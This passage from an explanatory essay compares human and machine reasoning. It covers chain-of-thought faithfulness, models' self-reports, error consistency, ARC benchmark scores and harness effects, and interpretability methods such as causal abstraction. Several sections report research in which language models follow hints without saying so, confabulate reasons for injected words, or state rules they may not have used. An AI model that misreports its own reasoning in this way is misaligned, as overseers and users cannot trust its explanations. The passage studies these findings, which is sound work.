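But the shoppers explained their choice after making it, while a chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it. It is more like thinking aloud, which Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended in 1980 against the general distrust of verbal reports. They argued that people who say what is on their minds while they work are usually more accurate than people who explain themselves later. A chain of thought doesn't automatically deserve the same confidence, because a network also does a lot of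 calculation that never appears in the text.

A model's chain of thought seems to reveal more when the model needs it to complete the task. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished chains of thought that rationalise an answer from those that carry out the computation. A model can follow a simple hint without mentioning it. When the researchers gave models tasks too hard to do without written steps, the models had much more difficulty hiding what they were doing. The results with hints therefore don't show that every chain of thought is a rationalisation.

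### Whether models can observe themselves

Researchers can make a comparison like Nisbett and Wilson's between participants and outsiders by using a second language model as the outsider. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions. A model predicted its own answers better than a second model predicted them, even though the second had learned from examples of the first model's behaviour. This suggests that the first model had some information about itself that the second lacked, though the advantage appeared only on simple tasks.

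In 2025, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald asked 21 models which sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model.

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues had more encouraging results the same year. They trained GPT-4o to choose between options such as flats or loans using particular weights for their features. They picked the weights at random, so general ideas about what matters in a flat would not have helped the model predict them. When asked how much each feature counted, the model reported the weights fairly accurately. Further training in reporting made its reports more accurate, including for choices where the researchers hadn't given it weights. Psychologists have no comparable way to train people, because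 they can't set the weights a person uses and then check that person's reports against them.

The most direct comparison with choice blindness comes from Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who published several experiments on Claude models in October 2025. He put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually said the word was an accident. He then repeated the test, but added a pattern of activity representing the word to the model's earlier processing. This time the model was more likely to say it had meant to write the word, and it made up a reason.

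The made-up reason looks like confabulation, but the model's first answer differs from that of most people who received the wrong photograph. Whether it accepted the word depended partly on the network's earlier internal activity, not only on the text. In another test, Lindsey added a concept to a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, even under the most favourable settings. That is some evidence of self-observation, but a bank couldn't rely on explanations with that success rate.

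For now, the bank would do better to treat a model's stated reasons as hypotheses. If the stated reason for recommending a refusal is a missed payment, a researcher can remove the missed payment and ask again in a new conversation. She should also change details missing from the explanation, such as the applicant's name or a remark from the branch manager. In the stocking experiment, a test that kept the stockings in the same order would not have shown that their position affected the shoppers' choices.

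## Reasoning and generalisation tests taken by people and machines

A person and a machine can get the same score on a test while judging cases differently. Suppose a bank gives a loan officer and its neural network the same 100 old applications and asks both to predict who repaid. Each gets 90 right, but her ten mistakes concern people with unusual jobs, while the network's ten concern people who had just moved house. Her reasons would then be a poor guide to how the network makes its decisions.

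### Whether the mistakes match

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared people and image classifiers picture by picture, using a measure they call error consistency. Two observers who are usually right will agree on most cases by luck alone, so the measure subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected share of cases on which both are right or both are wrong is

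*c*(chance) = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Error consistency is the observed agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

*κ* = (*c*(observed) − *c*(chance)) / (1 − *c*(chance))

A *κ* of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means both made mistakes on exactly the same cases. For the loan officer and the network, chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If they are both right or both wrong on 86 of the 100 applications, *κ* is 0.04/0.18, or about 0.22. They then share three of their ten mistakes, compared with the one expected by chance.

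In one of Geirhos and colleagues' tests, ten people and a range of networks labelled 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The average *κ* was 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, the classifier in the saliency-map experiment. CORnet-S behaved much like other networks by this measure, although its designers had modelled it on the primate visual system. Its *κ* was 0.07 with people and 0.71 with ResNet-50.

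A high *κ* can't prove that two systems use the same strategy. A low *κ* is stronger evidence that their strategies differ, though it isn't conclusive. If people's mistakes were all slips of attention, two people with the same strategy would make them on different pictures, so the *κ* of 0.33 between people is a better benchmark than 1. The measure also ignores which wrong answer each observer gave.

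In 2021, Geirhos and others reported that training neural networks on far more pictures often made their mistakes more like people's, but that a substantial gap remained.

Many networks of the time classified the cat with the elephant's skin as an elephant. They were relying on texture as a shortcut, a feature that gives the right answer on familiar examples but isn't what the task is about. The copyright tag in the horse pictures was also a shortcut. A network that relies on a shortcut can score very well until a test separates the shortcut from the intended feature, so out-of-distribution tests are more informative than further examples of the same kind.

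### What a failure shows

Different mistakes can also make two systems look less alike than they are. The distinction between competence (what a system is able to do) and performance (what it shows in a test) comes from Noam Chomsky's work on language. For example, an English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows that the right form is "swam". In 2020, Firestone argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers who compare people with machines had mostly neglected this distinction.

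Psychologists who study infants and animals can't assume that a subject who fails a test lacks the ability being tested. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When researchers show babies an object floating without support, the babies stare at it longer than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected it to fall. Making a test fairer can also confirm a difference. A chimpanzee might fail to learn English only because it has the wrong vocal tract, so researchers brought one up with sign language. It learned some signs but never learned the grammar.

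Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, each with an example from vision:

- Researchers can give the machine human limits. Engineers can alter a photograph of a cat so slightly that people see no change but a network answers "dog". When Elsayed and colleagues required the alteration to work through a model of the human retina, the cats began to look like dogs to people as well.
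- They can give people the machine's limits. Some networks confidently label meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "bagel". A network has to choose from a fixed list of labels, and when Zhou and Firestone made people do the same, they picked the network's label more often than chance.
- They can use different materials for each. People suddenly stop recognising an object when a cropped view of it becomes too small, while networks seemed to get worse gradually. But the researchers had chosen the crops by testing people. With crops chosen by testing a network, the network's accuracy dropped suddenly too.

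Kim and colleagues trained nine networks on simple relations between shapes. The networks easily learned whether two shapes were touching, but did little better than guessing at whether two shapes were the same. Firestone took this as a sign of a real difference between people and machines. It is less clear what the networks lacked. Other researchers had suggested feedback connections, but Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that these might not be necessary.

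An argument from competence can go too far, because a researcher can blame almost any failure on the test. Firestone points out that networks learn to classify by shape if their training pictures make texture useless. But the original network still relied on texture. A bank needs to know about the network it uses, even if it could have trained a different one.

### Two example sentences

In one case from language research, unequal conditions misled people. In the sentence "The dogs that the boy near the gates chases are noisy", the verb "chases" has to agree with "boy", although the plural nouns "dogs" and "gates" compete with it. In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues had language models choose between the singular and plural verb in such sentences. The models did worse than guessing in the hardest condition, which uses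 this pattern of nouns, while people in an earlier experiment had done better.

However, Lampinen (2024) points out in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* that those people had completed 40 practice trials and received feedback after every answer, while the models had no instructions or examples. Lampinen repeated the test with a larger model, Chinchilla, and put two correct sentences before each question, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy." Chinchilla then made fewer errors than people in every condition. With eight sentences, its error rate was below 10% throughout. A model with a tenth as many parameters also beat people.

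The two example sentences were simpler than the test sentences and used different words, which suggests that the model already knew the grammar and didn't learn it from them. Chinchilla also did much better than people in the hardest condition when it was given eight example sentences with no nesting at all. Lampinen thinks the examples mainly indicate what sort of text the model should continue. The internet is full of careless grammar, so a model trained to continue any kind of text may not produce the correct verb until something in the prompt suggests it, whereas people in a laboratory already know that the researcher wants the right answer.

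Lampinen also reanalysed the human data. The first time people saw the hardest type of sentence after their practice, they did not do clearly better than chance. They may have improved during the experiment, but the evidence is weak because there were only 55 people and each saw that type five times.

The comparison is still imperfect because the people looked for errors in Italian, while the models completed English sentences and had been trained on far more text than anyone could read. The result removes one reason to think the models lacked an ability, but it doesn't show that they analyse sentences the way people do.

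### Combining new instructions

People who learn a new verb, such as "to photobomb", can immediately use it in "photobomb twice" or "photobomb without laughing". Researchers call this ability to combine familiar parts in new ways compositional generalisation. Since the 1980s, some cognitive scientists have argued that neural networks lack it, or can acquire it only by imitating a system of rules.

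In *Human-like Systematic Generalization Through a Meta-Learning Neural Network* (2023), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested people and a neural network on the same made-up language, whose instructions produce rows of coloured circles. "Dax" means a red circle and "lug" a blue one, "lug fep" gives three blue circles, and "dax kiki lug" gives blue then red. A learner can work out from such examples that "fep" means "three times" and "kiki" swaps the order. If "zup" is yellow, "zup fep" should give three yellow circles, although the learner has never seen the two words together.

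The 25 participants gave exactly the right answer about 81% of the time. Networks trained in a standard way, on many examples of a single language, often fail on new combinations. Lake and Baroni instead trained their network on a long series of small languages in which the meanings of the words kept changing, so it had to work out each language from a few examples. The network then answered about 82% of the questions correctly. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as producing one circle for each word.

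The network's success shows that an ordinary network can learn to combine instructions without built-in rules. Its mistakes resembled people's, but this is less impressive because the researchers had included human-like mistakes in its training. On other tests, the network failed when the answer had to be longer than any it had practised. The network was trained on thousands of small languages about circles, whereas people had acquired their ability from ordinary life.

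"Generalisation" can therefore mean three things, which Filip Ilievski and colleagues separate in *Aligning Generalization Between Humans and Machines* (2025): the process of forming a rule or concept from examples, the resulting rule or concept, and its application to new cases. A test score directly measures only the last. Lake and Baroni's participants and network applied their knowledge about equally well, but they had learned in very different ways. Two systems can also pass the same test with different rules, as happened with a well-known set of puzzles.

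### Puzzles with coloured grids

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted to measure how well a system picks up a new skill from very little experience, because a system can score well on a familiar task through practice alone. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge that he thought all people share, such as what an object is, how to count, and simple geometry. He hoped this would make comparisons between people and machines fair.

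The puzzles were hard for machines at first. In a 2024 competition that offered $600,000 for exceeding 85%, the best program scored about 54%. Soon afterwards, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% or 88% on a similar set, depending on how much computation it used. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5% on the original test and 90.4% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

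*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev et al., 2023) tests whether a solver has grasped particular concepts. It has 16 groups of easier puzzles, each covering one concept, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", in many forms. People did far better than the machines of the time. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) still found a large gap between people and GPT-4, and GPT-4V, which received the puzzles as images, did much worse than the text-only version.

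### Right answers from the wrong rule

By 2025, the best models had matched people's accuracy on ConceptARC. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave o3 the puzzles as text, with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour. It produced the correct grid 77% of the time, compared with 73% for people, who saw images. The researchers also asked each model to state its rule, and judged whether the rule used the idea the puzzle was meant to test.

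In one puzzle, where numbers stand for colours, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right answer with a different rule, taking the second smallest of the numbers that appear least often. This rule fits all the examples only because of how the colours happened to be numbered. Telling a user that Claude had "picked the middle colour" would account for this answer but would not reliably predict Claude's answers to puzzles with different numbering.

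About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers could not classify the rules behind roughly another 19% of people's correct answers, where people had written nothing useful or clear. If all of those rules had been unintended too, which is unlikely, the human figure would be 26%. People also never saw the numbers, so they could not use them as a shortcut. Beger and colleagues accept that people might have done so if they had seen them, but their main point is that a high score on the text version doesn't establish human-like abstraction.

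A model might not have used the rule it stated, as the experiments with hints showed. Beger and colleagues checked a sample and found that the grid matched the stated rule more than 90% of the time, even when the grid was wrong. The stated rules are therefore better evidence than a justification that fits any answer, though the model could still have used another procedure that gives the same grids.

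When the models saw images, their scores underestimated their competence, in Firestone's terms, whereas their text scores overestimated it. Using programs it could write and run, o3 produced the correct grid only 29% of the time but stated the intended rule 40% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 6% and 24%. The models often understood the rule but misread the size of the grid or failed to draw the answer.

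A larger version of the test gives a better idea of how stable such rules are. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles and asked for ten answers to each, so that a rule that worked by chance would probably fail on at least one. They tested only models with public parameters. The most accurate, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but even the best model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

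Getting all ten grids right is a strict criterion. A person who understood every rule but slipped on one grid in ten would pass only 35% of the puzzles (0.9¹⁰). A model that got 63% of grids right, with its errors spread at random, would pass only about 1%. The models' correct answers therefore seem concentrated in puzzles whose rule they had inferred.

The models did best on puzzles about the centre of a grid and worst on counting, ordering, and judging whether things are the same. Kim's networks also failed at judging sameness, but the systems and tests are too different to assume a common cause. Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' internal activity grouped puzzles more by the operation they required, such as recolouring or moving an object, than by concepts such as "inside and outside". The models may well have formed abstractions that differ from the ones the puzzles' designers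 had in mind.

### What counts as the human score

Reports on these tests often say that "humans solve 100%" of the puzzles, and may also say that the average person scores 60%. Both can be true of the same test. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI series, kept a puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts, so people as a group solve every puzzle by design. The average person who took the test scored about 60%.

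These figures can be reconciled. Suppose ten people try each puzzle, and each has a 60% chance of solving it. The chance that fewer than two succeed is under 0.2%, so nearly every puzzle would qualify as solvable even though a typical person fails 40% of them. A model that scored 80% would beat the average person and still miss puzzles that some people can do. The average is the right baseline for judging whether a model does better than an ordinary person, and the group figure is the right one for judging whether people can still solve any puzzles that the model can't.

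In a study of about 1,700 people, participants averaged 64% on one set of puzzles from the original ARC. Some of their errors will have come from boredom or a misplaced click, whereas an algorithm doesn't tire, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes. Researchers who forget how often people fail may hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this mistake "anthropofabulation", and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that it threatens comparisons between people and neural networks.

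For the latest test, ARC-AGI-3, the two kinds of baseline are even further apart. It replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions, and the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. People solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. But the score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, it is

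(baseline actions / player's actions)²

with a maximum of 1. A player who takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. One who finishes every level but takes 44% more actions than the baseline scores 48%, which happens to be OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but people can clearly solve 100% of the games without scoring 100%.

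The machine's score also depends on the baseline. When the test came out in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's account of the September results instead uses the median player among those who finished the level. The median is easier to match, though it still leaves out everyone who gave up.

### Two scores for one model

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two record scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

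The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra had to write down any reasoning it would need later. The Provider Adapter harness preserved Astra's private reasoning between moves and summarised the conversation when it became too long. The table compares the two harnesses when Astra could do different amounts of reasoning.

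| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at its lowest setting with its memory intact than at its highest setting without it. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games after a similar change. OpenAI's engineers had noticed that the model was working out each game from scratch after every move.

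This resembles Lampinen's comparison because the people who played the games could remember their own plans, while the Standard harness made that difficult for the models. The Provider Adapter gives Astra no instructions on how to play. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings of this kind if they are available to every customer, but rejects software that contains knowledge about the test. The distinction is justified because Claude Opus 4.6, with a harness written for one game, scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

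Astra's 99.9% is therefore the better figure for comparing it with people, and its 62.7% is better for comparing it with other companies' models. News reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own coverage did this. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still a very large improvement in a few months.

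### Two readings of the high scores

On the more favourable reading, Astra's result is good evidence of the ability Chollet set out to measure. ARC Prize kept the games in the main test from the public, so Astra could not simply have memorised them. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected machines to need far more trial and error than people even when they succeeded. Astra's notes recorded the objects in a game, the rules those objects followed and its plan for the next few moves. In the Standard harness, Astra depended on these notes to carry its ideas forward, so they probably affected how it played.

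On the more sceptical reading, developers now know what these games are like and can train models on many similar ones, so a model might do well by recognising a type of game, as a student might by practising past papers. There is some evidence of this for Opus 5, though not for Astra. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on a private set of his own puzzle games and found that its improvement over its predecessor was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. When a game used common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before making a move. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. One private test can't establish how Anthropic trained Opus 5, but these results are what one would expect from practice on similar games.

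Both readings could be partly right, since people also solve puzzles faster after practising similar ones. The shortcuts that Beger and colleagues found give the sceptical reading some support, but they were found in 2025 models on a different test, and newer models may rely on them less. ARC Prize itself doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike most of a loan officer's work.

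Error consistency is hard to measure for a model that scores 99.9%, because it makes almost no errors. Researchers could instead compare action counts, to see whether Astra needs the most moves on the levels that people find hardest. They could also ask both people and models to state the rules of a game, as Beger and colleagues did, and then change the game so that the intended rule and the likely shortcuts lead to different moves. If Astra kept winning and its stated rules still predicted its moves, a person who read those rules would have good reason to rely on them in the next game.

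## Evidence from inside neural networks

If the bank's engineers suspect that its network refuses some people because of where they live, they can change the postcodes on old applications and see whether the scores change. If the scores change, the engineers know that postcodes matter, but not which part of the network to alter. Budding and Zednik (2024) argue in *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?* that most methods in explainable AI have either this weakness or the opposite one.

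Some methods use only a network's behaviour to explain it. LIME's substitute formula, for example, might predict the label "cat" from pointy ears even if nothing inside the network represents ears, which would leave an engineer with nothing to adjust. A researcher who studies the network's internal units instead might find one that responds to pointy ears. But switching it off may have no effect on the label "cat", and knowing about one unit doesn't let her predict what the whole network will do.

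Budding and Zednik think people need to be able to predict a system's behaviour and fix it before they can trust the system. For example, a bank must be able to predict whether its network will treat women and men equally, and fix the network if it won't. They recommend that researchers build cognitive models of AI systems, as psychologists do of people. The model has to reproduce the system's behaviour, and its parts have to correspond to something in the system that a researcher can change.

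The paper's first example is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers study a network's internal parts to work out the procedures it has learned. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic used it to study how language models learn from examples in a prompt. In the smallest network that could do this, they found components they called induction heads. If a text has mentioned "Ruth Byrne" and the word "Ruth" comes up again, an induction head finds what followed it the first time and makes the model more likely to predict "Byrne". Large language models also have induction heads, and disabling them makes the models much worse at learning from the prompt.

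This explanation meets Budding and Zednik's standard for one small ability, but nobody could predict from induction heads how a language model will judge a loan application. Budding and Zednik also warn that an ability may be spread over many layers, and that changing one part of a network could badly disrupt the others.

### Swapping a stored number

Their other example is causal abstraction, a way to test whether a network follows a particular procedure. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores the result somewhere, and then adds the third.

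To test this, a researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the activity at the place where she thinks it stores the sum of the first two numbers. She then runs it on (1, 2, 3), but replaces the activity at that place with her recording. If the hypothesis is right, the network now stores 9 instead of 3, so it should answer 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. If the place holds only the first number, the answer should be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

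One swap isn't enough to show that the network stores the sum of the first two numbers, because a network that stored the sum of the last two would also answer 12 (1 + 5 + 6). A recording from (4, 7, 9) would distinguish the two hypotheses, since storing the first two numbers gives 4 + 7 + 3 = 14 and storing the last two gives 1 + 7 + 9 = 17. With numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of inputs, and the hypothesis should hold for every pair.

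Few hypotheses about real networks do that well, so researchers report the share of swaps on which the network gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which Noah Goodman co-wrote, calls this share interchange intervention accuracy. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to measure faithfulness. The figure is informative only if many of the swaps should change the answer. If the bank's engineers swapped activity between applicants whom the network would refuse anyway, almost any hypothesis would score well.

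The swap test is stricter than the common method of training a small program, called a probe, to read information from a network's activity. Geiger and colleagues built a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. Ku and colleagues compare this problem to one in neuroscience, where a brain scan can show that activity accompanies a memory but not that it produces the memory. Neuroscientists therefore also use light to switch particular neurons on or off, and have implanted false memories in mice this way.

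Geiger and colleagues also applied causal abstraction to the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". They drew on logic to hypothesize that a network compares matching phrases, such as the two objects, and combines the results step by step. A network based on BERT was right 88% of the time, and swaps showed that it partly followed this procedure. An older type of network was right 46% of the time and showed no sign of following it.

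*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which Goodman also co-wrote, shows that a network can give the right answer every time and still fail the swap test. The network may use a different procedure, or the researcher may have looked in the wrong place. In the bank's network, for example, one unit's activity might equal debts plus income, and another's might equal debts minus income. Neither activity equals the debts, but their average does. The paper therefore describes a program that searches for such combinations of units and swaps them instead of single units.

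*Interpretability at Scale* applied a similar search to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. Alpaca's task was to determine whether a price fell between two limits. It checked each limit separately and combined the two yes-or-no results. This partly answers Budding and Zednik's concern that causal abstraction might not work on large models, but the task was very simple.

A powerful search can also find a meaningless match. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues showed that if the search may use combinations of any complexity, it can match almost any network to almost any procedure. In their experiments, language models with random parameters got perfect scores on the swap test even though they could not do the task. A high score is therefore good evidence only if the researcher has limited how complicated the match can be.

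### Donkey Kong transistors

In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on something people understand completely, the processor in several early home computers and games consoles. They simulated its 3,510 transistors while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Then they removed each transistor in turn to see what the processor could no longer do, much as neuroscientists study people with damage to part of the brain.

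Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 affected some games but not others. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needed does a small, general job, such as part of an addition, that the game happens to depend on, but a neuroscientist might conclude that it was specialised for Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although their job wasn't directly related to brightness. The methods found many real patterns but didn't explain how the processor works.

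Researchers who switch off units in a neural network can make the same mistake. If the bank's network stops refusing people with missed payments when one unit is off, that unit may represent missed payments, or it may do some general job that the calculation needs. Causal abstraction guards against this mistake better because it predicts a specific new answer, such as 12, which removing a part at random is unlikely to produce. But someone has to think of the right procedure before testing it, and an investigator who had never heard of binary arithmetic would not have thought to look for it in the processor.

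### Weak signals and simplified substitutes

Andrew Lampinen describes two further problems in *How cognitive science can contribute to AI*. First, networks represent some features much more strongly than others, even when they rely on them equally. Simple and common features tend to be represented more strongly than complicated or rare ones. Many methods for studying a network's activity keep the patterns that account for most of the variation and discard the rest. Suppose the bank's network relies equally on missed payments and on a complicated relation between job history and housing. If missed payments cause ten times as much variation in its activity, a researcher using such a method may conclude that the other feature hardly matters.

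Brain researchers face this problem too, since they also tend to look for the strongest signals. They can't easily tell how much they have missed, whereas Lampinen and colleagues could train small networks on tasks in which they knew how much each feature mattered.

The second problem arises when researchers replace part of a network with something simpler. Language models use a mechanism called attention to weight each earlier word. To make attention easier to follow, a researcher might keep only the word with the largest weight. This changes little if the weights are 0.95 and 0.05, but if they are 0.51 and 0.49, it discards almost half the information. If the model's training data contains mostly cases like the first, the simplified version will seem to be an excellent copy.

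Lampinen reports that such copies can behave like the original on familiar cases but differ from it systematically out of distribution, where either one may be right when the other is wrong. LIME's formula has a similar weakness. An explanation based on the inside of a network therefore still needs to be tested on unusual cases.

### Whether pictures of a unit help people

An explanation of how a network works internally also has to make sense to people. One popular method, feature visualisation, starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it to activate a chosen unit as strongly as possible. The resulting images are often striking, with repeated eyes, fur or curves, and seem to show what the unit responds to.

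In 2020, Judy Borowski, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues used methods from the psychology of perception to test whether feature visualisations help people predict what activates a unit in a neural network. Participants saw pictures that activated a unit strongly and others that had the opposite effect, and predicted which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time with feature visualisations and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs that activated the unit strongly, which were included only as a baseline. They also answered faster and felt more confident with the ordinary photographs.

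The photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because people could look for a resemblance between photographs. In 2021, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tried a test that depended more on knowing what caused the unit's response. They covered part of a photograph, such as a dog's head, in one copy and a different part in another, and asked people which change would affect the unit more. People were right 60% of the time without help, 68% with feature visualisations and 66% or 67% with ordinary photographs and similar alternatives. The visualisations helped a little, but no more than much simpler methods.

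These are prediction tests for a single unit, and they show why researchers shouldn't judge a visualisation by how informative it looks. In 2023, Zimmermann and two other researchers published results from the same kind of test on nine image networks. The units of newer and larger networks were no easier to understand than those of GoogLeNet, a network from 2014.

### The search for a circuit

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often look for a circuit, a small group of units that can produce some behaviour without the rest of the network. A network with only 100 units contains 2¹⁰⁰ possible groups, or about 10³⁰. Trying them all would take too long, and Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved in 2024 that for many versions of this problem, no other method is likely to be fast on every network either. The time needed can grow so quickly with the size of the network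 that the search becomes impractical. In many cases, accepting an approximate answer doesn't help.

Less ambitious searches can be quick. A researcher who only wants a circuit with at least one necessary unit can put 1,000 units in a row and test whether the first 500 are sufficient. If they are, she tests the first 250, and if not, the first 750. After about ten tests, she will find a unit whose addition makes the set sufficient. The circuit may also contain hundreds of units that contribute nothing, but she knows one place where an intervention would work.

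These proofs concern the hardest possible cases. A trained network may be easier to search, and Elhage and colleagues did find induction heads. But a researcher who has found one circuit for refusing loans usually can't claim that it is the smallest or only circuit that produces those refusals.

### A workspace inside Claude

Theories from cognitive science can suggest what to look for inside a neural network. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, the brain contains many specialised systems that work separately and unconsciously. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where all of them can use it. People can then talk about it, keep it in mind and reason with it. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed a version that describes the neurons involved.

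Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. They began with patterns of activity that a model could put into words. For each layer *ℓ*, they calculated

*J*(*ℓ*) = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(*ℓ*)

where *h*(*ℓ*) is the activity in that layer and *h*(final) is the activity in the last layer, from which the model chooses its next word. The derivative measures how a small change in one affects the other, including at later points in the text. Averaging over 1,000 texts separates a general tendency to say a word from whatever the model is doing in one particular text. The result is a direction of activity for each word in the model's vocabulary. The researchers call the part of the activity that a small number of these directions can account for the J-space.

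One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the J-space, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, these swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

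The J-space also illustrates Lampinen's point about weak signals. In a test with 90 questions, the researchers used another method to find the model's representation of the hidden step. Only about 10–15% of its variance lay in the J-space. Swapping this part changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time, compared with 28% for swapping the rest. When they swapped the rest while holding the relevant part of the J-space fixed, the 28% fell to 6%. A method that kept only the strongest signals could easily have missed the part that most affected the answer.

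Global workspace theory also predicts that routine processing does not need the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by giving Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
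| Give the word for "hello" in it | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Spot an added French sentence | Yes | Yes |

The same pattern held across eight passages. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in every task, including those where replacing it made no difference. So finding a word there is not enough to show that the model is using it. Researchers still need to replace the word and check whether the result changes.

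In another experiment, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each point in the text. The model could still classify the tone of a text or answer multiple-choice questions. It became much worse at tasks such as completing analogies, and at the heaviest setting it failed almost every question with a hidden step. Anthropic says in a public summary that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", which overstates the result. The model did much better at maths problems when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly, presumably because it could keep the intermediate results in the text.

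### How far the comparison goes

If the J-space is a shared workspace, changing one word in it should affect every task that uses the word. Replacing "France" with "China", for example, should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Gurnee and colleagues tried 192 such swaps, using countries, months, animals and numbers, and 76 produced the predicted answer. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. The swaps worked best for countries and badly for numbers, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in a way that doesn't match the words for them.

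The method can only name concepts that match a single word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary, so it would have trouble with "debt-to-income ratio". It also produces a list of words without showing how they are related, so a list containing "brother", "debt" and "applicant" would not show who owes the money.

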